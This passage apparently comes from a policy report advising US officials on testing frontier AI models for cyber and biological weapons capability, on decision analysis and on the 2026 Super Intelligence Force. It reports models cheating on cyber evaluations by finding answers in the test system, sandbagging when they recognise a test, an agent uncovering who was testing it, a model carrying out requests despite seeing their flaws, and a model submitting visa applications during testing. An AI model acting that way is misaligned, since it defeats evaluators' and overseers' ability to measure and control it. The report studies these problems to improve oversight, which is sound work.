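For ten attempts, *p* is about 31%, so a model that fails all ten may still have a true success rate near 30%. Officials who read that a model did not succeed should ask how many attempts it made.

Officials deciding how to protect networks may care more about whether the model can complete the attack at all, and one genuine success would show that it can. Even at a 7% success rate, the bottom of the April interval, an attacker who tried ten similar networks would have a roughly even chance of getting into at least one.

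Testers also have to decide in advance when to stop running attempts. If they keep going until the result looks right, the usual confidence interval is no longer valid. UK AISI has published optstop, a tool that runs more attempts where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

These intervals apply only to the network the testers used. A hundred attempts on The Last Ones would measure the model's success rate there very well, but would not show how it would do on a hospital's network. Five attempts on each of six networks may be more useful to officials than 30 on one.

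### Why a score can be wrong

A model can fail a test for many reasons besides a lack of ability, so testers should check a reassuring result at least as carefully as an alarming one. Charnock and colleagues argue that more time and resources reduce both false alarms and missed capabilities, because testers can repeat their tests and better understand the results.

Unclear instructions, or an agent program that cuts off output the model needs, can make a model look less capable than it is. UK AISI uses a simple agent program for its puzzles so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates the models' abilities. A skilled attacker would keep improving the instructions and agent program until they worked.

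Testers should ask the developer for its best set-up and spend a fixed number of days improving it on practice tasks that they leave out of the final score. They should put the same effort into the comparison models, or the new model will look better because the testers worked harder on it. Reading the records of failed attempts also helps, since a broken tool or a refusal is usually easy to spot.

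A small token budget has a similar effect. UK AISI limits its puzzles to 2.5 million tokens, but performance on its ranges was still improving at 100 million. GPT-5.5 missed one of the six longest puzzles under the limit but solved it on every attempt without it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a tester who stopped each run at 2.5 million would almost certainly have recorded 12 failures instead of 12 successes.

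Testers should run the model at several token budgets and plot its success rate against the number of tokens used. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, they should report the score as a minimum. Officials can then ask how much more a determined attacker could spend.

Leaked tasks usually make a model look more capable than it is. If the solution to a task is online, it may be in the model's training data. Testers can write new tasks and keep them private, or use software released after the model's training data ends. They can also compare scores on old public tasks with scores on new private ones. A much higher score on the public tasks suggests that the model has memorized answers. Testers who send private tasks to a developer's servers need an agreement that the developer will not train on them.

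Models can also inflate their scores by cheating, for example by finding the answer in the test system instead of carrying out the attack. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It says its staff read the records by hand before publishing and know of no cheating they missed in the results, but they do not guarantee that there was none. Testers should not count an attempt won by cheating as a success at the task, but they should still describe it to officials, because breaking into the scoring system may take real skill.

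A model may behave differently if it recognises it is in a test. It could hold back, which researchers call sandbagging, and so appear less dangerous than it is. It could also attack more freely because it assumes nothing in the test is real.

Models can find more clues about where they are being tested than testers expect. UK AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

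Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution about its tests of the model's behaviour. It warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and said readers should also consider its findings on the model's awareness of being tested.

To reduce the risk of being misled by a model that recognises a test, testers can remove names and other clues, make the network look like one in regular use, and read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. They can also run the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without, and compare the scores. If the developer allows it, they can train the model briefly on similar tasks, since a sudden jump in its score may mean that it had been holding back. A model that recognises tests without saying so in its reasoning could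 still get past some of these checks, so testers should tell officials which ones they ran.

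## Testing a reported biological capability

Cyber testers can let a model attack a practice network to see whether it gets in, but nobody can responsibly let a model help make a dangerous pathogen to see whether that works. Testers of biological capability instead examine parts of the process, use harmless substitutes, or ask experts to judge plans that nobody will carry out. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

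Making a virus also takes practical skill. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that it "is not as simple as introducing a DNA or RNA molecule into cells". Someone has to work out why an experiment failed and fix it. People learn much of this at the laboratory bench, so a written test can miss that barrier entirely.

Laboratory tests are slow. The largest public trial of novices working with AI models ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and the results came out almost six months after it ended. The test materials can also be dangerous, because an attacker might learn something from a question hard enough to reveal a serious capability, or from a good answer to it. Testers have to protect both the questions and the answers, which makes it harder for outsiders to check their work.

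SecureBio, a non-profit that writes many of the tests developers use, expects no single clear line between safe and dangerous capability in biology. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* contrasts this with cyber, where a model can find a flaw, write the attack and run it entirely on computers. In biology, a model can give more or less help, and someone still has to do the physical work. Before choosing a test, officials should therefore decide who they are worried about and which part of the work those people can't already do.

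### Five kinds of biological test

In one of the hypothetical reports ranked earlier, academics say a deployed model outscored virologists on an exam. CAISI could start by checking the exam, then move to slower and more realistic tests if the claim held up. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Kind of test | What happens | What a strong result supports | What the test misses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
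| Written knowledge test | The model answers expert questions that software can mark | The model knows specialist material | Whether a user would ask the right question or could act on the answer | Days |
| Protocol troubleshooting | The model explains why an experiment failed | It can help with problems that often stop beginners | Manual skill, and problems that a beginner describes badly | Days |
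| Expert red-teaming | Specialists question the model at length and rate its help | The model offers help that is otherwise hard to find | How well the same people would do without the model | Weeks |
| Long planning task | People with the model, or the model alone, write a complete plan for experts to grade | The model can connect many steps | Whether the plan would work | Weeks |
| Laboratory trial | Randomly chosen groups do harmless laboratory work with and without the model | The model improves people's physical work | Getting materials, handling real pathogens, and anything a newer model can do | Months |

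The exam in the hypothetical report resembles SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions. According to Hindustan Times, three dozen leading experts who took portions of it averaged 22%. Novices who could consult models scored 28% in a study by Scale AI, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own.

The novices did much worse than the models alone. Differences between the models may explain some of the gap, but people also get less from a model when they ask poor questions or reject correct answers. A model that outscores virologists on an exam may therefore give a beginner only modest help.

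The test also no longer distinguishes well between the best models. Mythos 5 scored 56% and Mythos Preview 57%, but a panel of biodefence specialists from the consultancy Deloitte judged Mythos 5 more capable overall.

Refusals can distort scores as well. SecureBio combines several tests into one index of biological capability, and some newer models score lower than older ones from the same developer because they refuse more questions. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes SecureBio's separate test for safeguards. SecureBio gave 52 models requests they should decline, and the results ranged over more than 90 percentage points. Two models with the same knowledge could therefore pose very different risks to the public.

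A written test can be quick if the developer cooperates. SecureBio had access to two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026, with the biological filters off. The model scored higher than every human expert on the question-and-answer tests. Its results on tasks it had to carry out itself were strong but less conclusive.

Such tasks come closer to real work. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that SecureBio ran a script from its benchmark for AI agents three times in a real laboratory, and every run assembled the intended DNA. SecureBio warns that the benchmark covers a small part of what an attacker would need. The result still matters because laboratory machines that follow a model's script could make a user's lack of manual skill less of an obstacle.

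Red-teamers can look for dangers that no exam covers. The specialists who questioned Mythos 5 praised its grasp of the literature and its ability to combine different fields, and two biologists rated it as good as a knowledgeable specialist or better. The specialists also found invented citations, over-complicated designs and optimistic plans that the model withdrew when challenged. It often noticed a scientific flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway. These details are more useful to officials than an overall rating, but they come from a few people's impressions. An expert may also succeed with a model where a novice would not notice its errors.

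Planning exercises show whether the model can help over many steps. In Anthropic's trial of catastrophic biological scenarios, five teams of three people used Mythos 5 to write plans. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, with the least uplift in acquiring and producing the agent. Every plan had at least one critical gap.

Anthropic also ran an exercise on a defensive problem, protecting crops from an invented pathogen. Six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outperformed all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. The teams had 16 hours to develop their strategies, and graders estimated that each strategy would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

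Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but the evidence for that is fairly weak. If all six teams had been equally good, general biologists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. No teams worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

A better planning study needs a comparison group and many more participants, who are hard to recruit. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift whose organisers invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable "red teams" across the four fields. An agency that starts recruiting after a report arrives will probably finish too late.

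### The trial by Hong and colleagues

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on laboratory uplift. Researchers at Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

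All participants had four hours of training in using language models. They then worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that researchers use as a harmless carrier of genes, and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus formed the core sequence, which modelled the main steps in making a virus from its genetic code. Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three as the main measure.

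| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, participants who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Uplift on the core sequence was 5.2% − 6.6%, or minus 1.4 percentage points. With so few successes, that difference means little. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true rate with models could have been about a quarter of the rate without them or more than twice as high.

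The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and 153 people would have been enough to detect a gap of that size. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, such as a rise in completion from about 7% to about 12%. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

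Other results point towards some uplift. The group with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of that group reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A person who gets far in a task passes many of these steps, so the 22 comparisons are not independent evidence. The advantage in cell culture fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059), and met it only when the researchers excluded people with poor attendance.

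After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that novices with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as those with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, about 28% could do it with a model, with an interval from 15% to 52%.

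The interval includes no effect and even a negative effect, so the trial does not show that the models gave large uplift. It also includes a doubling, which could matter a lot if many people tried. The estimate is evidence against average gains much above 2.6-fold for novices on tasks like these, but it is less secure than a result from an analysis the researchers had planned.

The participants' records suggest why the models did not help more. Models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and 40% of the people who had models never gave them an image. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Bad advice therefore held participants back, as did a lack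 of manual skill, and more accurate models might help more.

The trial left out parts of a real attack, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so its success rates don't predict how many novices could make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board that approved publication. Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design. They also registered the main measure in advance, which would have made it hard to change the question to suit a funder.

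### Why the trial cannot settle the question for 2026 models

Participants used models from mid-2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, so people could use them only in its last weeks. A better model might give the correct sequence where an older one failed, and people have had more practice with such tools since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate of what the most advanced models could do.

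Models also increasingly work as agents that run other programs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, explains that such a system can be more capable than the model alone and can give users help that the model would otherwise restrict. Participants in the 2025 trial, however, mostly asked questions and tried to follow the answers.

The same review describes a study from early 2026 in which novices did biology tasks on a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This is consistent with the laboratory trial, because a model can do much of a digital task itself. The two results suggest that uplift will appear first in planning and analysis, and will grow in laboratory work as machines take over the physical steps.

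No laboratory trial of similar size appears to have been published with 2026 models. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that major models could reliably write scientific protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times. This is serious evidence about the written help models can give, but it does not show how many novices could follow the protocols. Anthropic included red-teaming with CAISI in its biological tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but CAISI does not seem to have published any biological results of its own.

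### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Without a government threshold for biology, officials mostly have to work with those that developers set. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons.

- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic harm.
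- CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the rare experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing one, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit them.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capability in June 2026 but judged that it had not reached CB-2. It described the CB-2 judgement as much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July and, "with some uncertainty", about Mythos 5.1 in September.

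The CB-1 judgement does not contradict the trial, even though the trial's participants had roughly the background that CB-1 describes. Anthropic was judging a newer model, and it assumes that a model this strong has reached CB-1 unless there is compelling evidence that it hasn't. The trial does not provide that evidence, because it could not exclude a doubling of success. Adding safeguards on this basis is reasonable, but an official should not quote "CB-1" as proof that novices can now make biological weapons.

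The trial provides almost no evidence about CB-2 because it did not include experts. Anthropic's evidence for CB-2 included the crop exercise, strong scores at predicting how changes to a harmless virus affect it, and reports from red-teamers that Mythos 5 did work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant. Anthropic weighed this against the model's lack of original ideas, since it mainly recombined published knowledge, and its poor judgement, since it tended to go along with a user's plan even after finding a flaw in it.

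A model can be dangerous because it helps experts, even if it can't replace them. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", even though it falls short of the CB-2 threshold. Officials worried about a foreign state's weapons programme should give that statement more weight than the missed threshold, because the state may already employ experts and want them to work faster.

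An outside review posted on LessWrong, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably has not reached CB-2 but points out that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that people had two to ten times more resources than the model in one design test, which could make the model look weaker than it is. They also object that Anthropic did not ask any outside organisation to check the biological and chemical findings before release.

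Anthropic let SecureBio review the unredacted chemical and biological part of its February 2026 risk report. Homeland Security Newswire lists this as the first review of its kind. Such a review can find mistakes in the report's reasoning, but CAISI would still need to test the model itself to find out what Anthropic's tests had missed.

### Biological design models

Some AI models produce DNA, RNA or protein sequences instead of text. Researchers use these biological design models to develop medicines, but someone could also use them to look for more harmful versions of a pathogen or toxin. Stanford University and the Arc Institute report that two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, helped design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that sixteen of the designs worked (*Silicon meets DNA*, Hindustan Times).

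Most of the tests described so far don't suit biological design models, which can't answer exam questions or coach a novice. Testers can compare a model's predictions with unpublished measurements of harmless biological material. But only a laboratory experiment can show whether a new design works, and nobody should build a dangerous one to test it. Design models are also most useful to people who already have expertise, so a trial with novices would understate the danger.

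Biological models can be quite small. Executive Order 14110, now repealed, used a threshold of 10²³ calculations for them, a thousandth of its general threshold. The same figure appears in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024). A university group could build a model of this size without any contact with the government's testers.

Officials can use existing risk ratings to decide which tools to examine first. Homeland Security Newswire's *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025) describes a RAND project that found 1,107 biological AI tools, chose 57 of the most advanced for closer study, and had two experts grade each one. The project rated them red, amber or green by their potential for misuse, their maturity and how easily people could get them. It used only public information, so its ratings are better suited to setting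 priorities than to deciding whether a particular tool is safe.

General models may soon make specialised biological models easier to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents could coordinate several such tools, plan experiments and direct automated laboratories. CAISI should test an advanced general model connected to the best available design tools, because neither may appear especially dangerous when tested alone.

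### Who would run the test

CAISI would lead the testing. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan gives it the lead role in national-security evaluations, working with agencies with biological expertise, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains. CAISI can bring in those agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce.

For the exam report, CAISI could spend the first week testing the model and several older ones on a set of private questions. Biologists from the Energy Department's laboratories and Homeland Security could then question the model for two or three weeks, with Health and Human Services advising on particular pathogens. A laboratory trial would take too long to inform this decision, but CAISI could pay an outside laboratory to run one every year with the newest models, so that officials would have a recent baseline when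 a report arrived.

CAISI may lack the people and money for a yearly trial. Steph Guerra, who built up NIST's ability to evaluate models for national-security risks, says in *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (RAND, 2026) that she now works at RAND. The trial would also compete with CAISI's other work for a small budget.

The table compares the arrangements for biology with those for cyber under Executive Order 14409.

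| Function | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Leads unclassified tests | CAISI | CAISI |
| Classified benchmark set up by executive order | Yes | No |
| Decides that a model has crossed a government threshold | Director of NSA | Nobody |
| Basis for access before release | CAISI's agreements and the order's voluntary scheme | CAISI's agreements |

If CAISI found a dangerous biological capability in a model, it could tell the White House and other agencies, but no official would be responsible for declaring that the model had exceeded a risk threshold. The developer could release the model while the agencies argued about what the result meant.

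Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. The lab is meant to speed up medical research as well as prevent misuse. If it also tests the two companies' models, it will need rules that stop its funders from influencing the findings.

### The proposed AI threat fusion centre

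Testers also need to know what real attackers are trying to do. Intelligence agencies may know which step a terrorist group is stuck on, and developers can see what suspicious users ask their models, but neither can easily tell the other. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman 2026, War on the Rocks) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center to connect them. Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction.

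The centre would be a permanent body with secure buildings and computers, and staff from both government and companies. It would do three main jobs:

1. It would combine intelligence with companies' reports of suspicious users, and pass warnings in both directions.
2. It would run classified evaluations of advanced models, based on what attackers are known to want.
3. It would advise on which scientific findings are too dangerous to publish, and share warnings in a crisis.

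Hersman would begin with biology because she thinks cyber already has better channels. She suggests the National Counterterrorism Center as a model for the centre's legal powers and oversight. The June memorandum NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days, until early October, to build partnerships with industry on threat intelligence and joint testing. She wanted the agencies to include the centre in that work.

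Hersman recognises several obstacles. Security clearances take a long time and are open only to US citizens, so she would clear a small core of experts, give others one-time briefings, and write less secret versions of reports for wider use. The centre could ease some of the companies' antitrust worries by combining anonymised data itself. Export-control law is harder to deal with. A company that passes on a controlled finding about weapons could face civil or criminal penalties, so staying silent may be safer unless Congress changes the law.

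Trust may be the biggest obstacle. Hersman wants a firewall to keep regulators and law enforcement from using the shared information to punish anyone, but a company could reasonably doubt that the government would respect it. If the centre told the White House that a model could help make a new pathogen, a promise to the developer probably wouldn't stop the President from acting. A strict firewall could also keep the FBI from acting on a report about a dangerous user. The rules would have to separate evidence about users from evidence that might count against the company.

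The centre could also duplicate CAISI's work, since CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing. Giving CAISI more cleared staff and an intelligence liaison would cost less, although developers might then worry about sharing trade secrets with a unit that also tests their competitors. Classified results would be hard for outside biologists to check, as with NSA's benchmark.

Other proposals rely more on independent testers. SecureBio wants standard biological tests and independent evaluations of every model that the government buys or uses, with legal protection for developers that fix the problems found. SecureBio is an evaluator, so it would benefit from such a rule. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center suggest that the government license private auditors, who would work to NIST or CAISI standards. Outside testers could measure a model's general abilities and publish their methods,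 but they would not know what a particular terrorist group lacked.

The proposals could work together, with independent testers running the standard exams and a small classified team checking the results against intelligence. None of them settles who would declare that a model had crossed a biological threshold, which SecureBio explicitly leaves to policymakers. The White House could give an official that responsibility now, well before any new centre could open. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, which helps develop virology benchmarks, expects a "Mythos moment" in biology within a year, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

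## Moving from test results to a decision

Officials can learn from a test roughly what a model can do, but they also have to predict who will use that ability and how much any measure would help. OpenAI rated Astra at its own Critical level and still began releasing it to selected customers two days later. Suppose two models each take over the same practice network in 30% of attempts. One runs only on its developer's servers for 200 vetted customers, while the developer of the other will publish the model's weights on Friday. An official could reasonably leave the first model in use and ask the second model's developer to wait.

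The questions that officials asked when the report arrived still matter: how well the safeguards hold, how easily attackers can get the model, and whether attackers already have something as good. Officials should still prefer reversible measures and take into account the benefits that legitimate users would lose.

Governments also have to consider how ready defenders are. Defenders may be able to repair a flaw in an office program overnight, but a flaw in industrial equipment can stay open for years because operators rarely replace the machines. In biology, defenders may need a new vaccine.

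### A worked example

An agency receives a report that an unreleased model can break into up-to-date company networks. The figures in this example are hypothetical. Before any test, officials estimate a 20% chance that the model has this capability. CAISI's test detects the capability 80% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent.

It helps to imagine 1,000 such reports. The capability is real in 200 of them, and the test detects it in 160. It is absent in the other 800, but the test gives a false alarm in 80. So 160 of the 240 positive results are correct, or about 67%. Among the 760 negative results there are 40 missed capabilities, or about 5%. The same calculation as formulas is:

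- after a positive result: (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 67%
- after a negative result: (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 5%

One positive result in three is wrong, even though the test is fairly good, because most of the reports were false to begin with.

A measure is worth taking when:

probability × share of harm prevented × harm > cost of the measure

Suppose the capability would cause $4 billion of harm if the government did nothing. Officials could take a precaution, such as privately warning software makers and asking the developer to wait two weeks, which costs $0.1 billion and prevents 30% of the harm. They could also restrict the model to vetted organisations, which costs $1 billion and prevents half the harm. Dividing each cost by the harm that the measure would prevent gives the lowest probability that justifies it:

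- restriction: 1 ÷ (0.5 × 4) = 50%
- precaution: 0.1 ÷ (0.3 × 4) ≈ 8%

With only the report to go on, the probability that the model has the dangerous capability is 20%, which is high enough to justify the precaution but not the restriction. A positive test raises the probability to 67%, which justifies the restriction too. A negative test lowers it to 5%, and officials can end the precaution.

The table gives the expected loss from each choice, which is the remaining harm plus the cost of the measures, averaged over the two possibilities. It assumes the two measures prevent different parts of the harm, so together they prevent 80%.

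| Choice | Loss if the capability is real | Loss if it is absent | Expected loss on the report alone (20%) | After a positive test (67%) | After a negative test (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $4.0bn | $0 | $0.80bn | $2.67bn | **$0.21bn** |
| Precaution | $2.9bn | $0.1bn | **$0.66bn** | $1.97bn | $0.25bn |
| Restriction | $3.0bn | $1.0bn | $1.40bn | $2.33bn | $1.11bn |
| Both | $1.9bn | $1.1bn | $1.26bn | **$1.63bn** | $1.14bn |

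### When the inputs are guesses

Real officials would not know any of these figures well. They could base the starting probability on how earlier reports from similar senders turned out, but few such reports exist. The test's error rates are even harder to estimate, because testers rarely learn that they missed something.

Small changes in the estimates can reverse the decision on the restriction. If the starting probability is below about 11%, a positive test still leaves it under the 50% needed to justify the restriction. If the test gives false alarms 20% of the time instead of 10%, a positive result raises the probability to exactly 50%, and the restriction only breaks even. The decision depends just as much on the estimate of harm.

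| Harm if nobody acts | Restriction needs | Precaution needs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | 100% | 17% | Precaution on the report alone; restriction never worthwhile |
| $4bn | 50% | 8% | Precaution on the report alone; restriction after a positive test |
| $20bn | 10% | 2% | Both on the report alone; keep the precaution even after a negative test |

In every row of the table, the report alone is enough to justify the precaution, so officials can take it while they still disagree about how much harm to expect. They would have to resolve that disagreement before imposing the restriction. For a biological capability, reasonable estimates of harm could differ by a factor of a thousand, and another week of testing would do little to narrow the range.

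The measures may also overlap. If the restriction prevents only half of the harm that the precaution leaves, the probability required to justify adding it rises from 50% to about 71%, and one positive test is no longer enough. A second positive test would raise the probability to about 94%, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. A team that reruns its own test on the same faulty network will probably make the same mistake.

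Some officials may prefer a worst-case rule, which ignores probability and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome is $1.9 billion with both measures and $2.9 billion with the precaution alone. Under this rule, the government would therefore adopt both measures before any test and keep them even after a negative result. The rule is attractive when the harm could be catastrophic and the probability is little more than a guess. But it would lead the government to restrict almost any model that someone reported as dangerous enough, even if the report came from a rival company with no evidence.

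A milder rule minimises the largest possible regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best one in hindsight. Taking only the precaution could turn out $1.0 billion worse than the best choice, and taking both could turn out $1.1 billion worse, so this rule narrowly favours the precaution alone. Officials should probably use expected losses for most cyber reports and keep the worst-case rule for irreversible harm, such as the publication of weights that might help someone start a pandemic.

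### Who decides when agencies disagree

Agencies can use their own powers without waiting for others to agree, as NSA can with its determination on covered frontier models, but no agency can decide for the whole government. Disputes over national security normally go to the National Security Council. Deputies meet first, then department heads, and the President decides if they still disagree.

Personal access to the President has also mattered a great deal in 2026. In May, Trump scrapped a planned order for extended government reviews of AI models. According to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser David Sacks persuaded him to do so, reportedly in a last-minute call. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared AI-led attacks on banks, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles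 then persuaded Trump to sign a slimmed-down version.

In the following months, Wiles, Bessent and other officials met almost daily to discuss AI risks. The NSA and the CIA took part in some evaluations, and senior Health and Human Services officials sometimes joined the meetings about biological weapons. Company heads also called Trump directly. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, stalled a plan for an industry-funded standards body that Google's Demis Hassabis had promoted.

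An agency with good evidence can lose the argument to someone who speaks to the President later. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order took the model offline, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, but Transformer expects this would mostly let CAISI do its current work somewhat better.

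The White House could reduce the confusion by naming one official to settle disputes about capability reports within, say, 48 hours. Departments could still appeal to the President, but the developer would know whose decision to follow in the meantime.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group meant to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. Hindustan Times also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, with Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according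 to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The Force has 120 days to produce recommendations, but accounts differ on when the period began. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, which would put the deadline at 12 February 2027. MeriTalk (2026) counts from the announcement, which would put the deadline at 1 February.

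At its first meeting the Force set up three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*:

- Michael leads the one on reporting and response, and will develop ways for developers to warn the government early about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues".
- Kupor leads the one on critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson leads the one on law enforcement and responsibility.

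The Force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of models. Sacks will lead the study, drawing on experts including Nobel laureates, according to Asianet Newsable. He has said that existing product-liability and fraud laws are largely sufficient for AI models, and his firm has stakes in many AI start-ups. Officials who use the study should therefore check its conclusions against the evidence it cites.

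The Force had taken a hard line on reporting even before that meeting. Anthropic told the government in October that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website during testing. In response, the Force's leaders said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that doing so was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement included no details of enforcement or penalties.

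A statement from a task force cannot by itself create a legal duty. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would act against wrongdoing, but a company that keeps a worrying test result to itself may not have broken any law they enforce. The Force's charter reportedly proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to notify the government of breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. Clayton said on 17 October that mandatory reporting was under consideration, according to MeriTalk. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports, based on a White House account, that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

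Such a duty might not cover capabilities that developers find in closed tests, unless they count as "other issues". Michael's committee could close this gap by adding a capability threshold to what developers must report, with a deadline counted from the date of the test result.

Companies also worry that a frank report could be used against them in court. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a useful report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to know.

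On 12 November the Force's members discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks and software flaws without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Michael also described progress on national standards for developers' reports. Officials at the meeting urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic article that relays Bloomberg's reporting. Limiting liability may encourage some companies to report incidents, but agencies that refrain from penalizing a company cannot stop customers or victims from suing it.

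On 3 December, officials met companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. These controls concern models that enter systems in unexpected ways. They may produce more incident reports, but would reveal less about what a model could do if an attacker instructed it.

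The Force does not appear to have published its final recommendations by early December. Congress could create a more durable duty by making incident reporting to Congress mandatory. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that this might attract very large majorities in both chambers, though he is unsure. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November, so they would need Republican support to reach 60 Senate votes or override a veto.

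### A decision memo

The decision-maker should receive a memo of no more than two pages. The table gives a template, filled in for the worked example after a positive test.

| Heading | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
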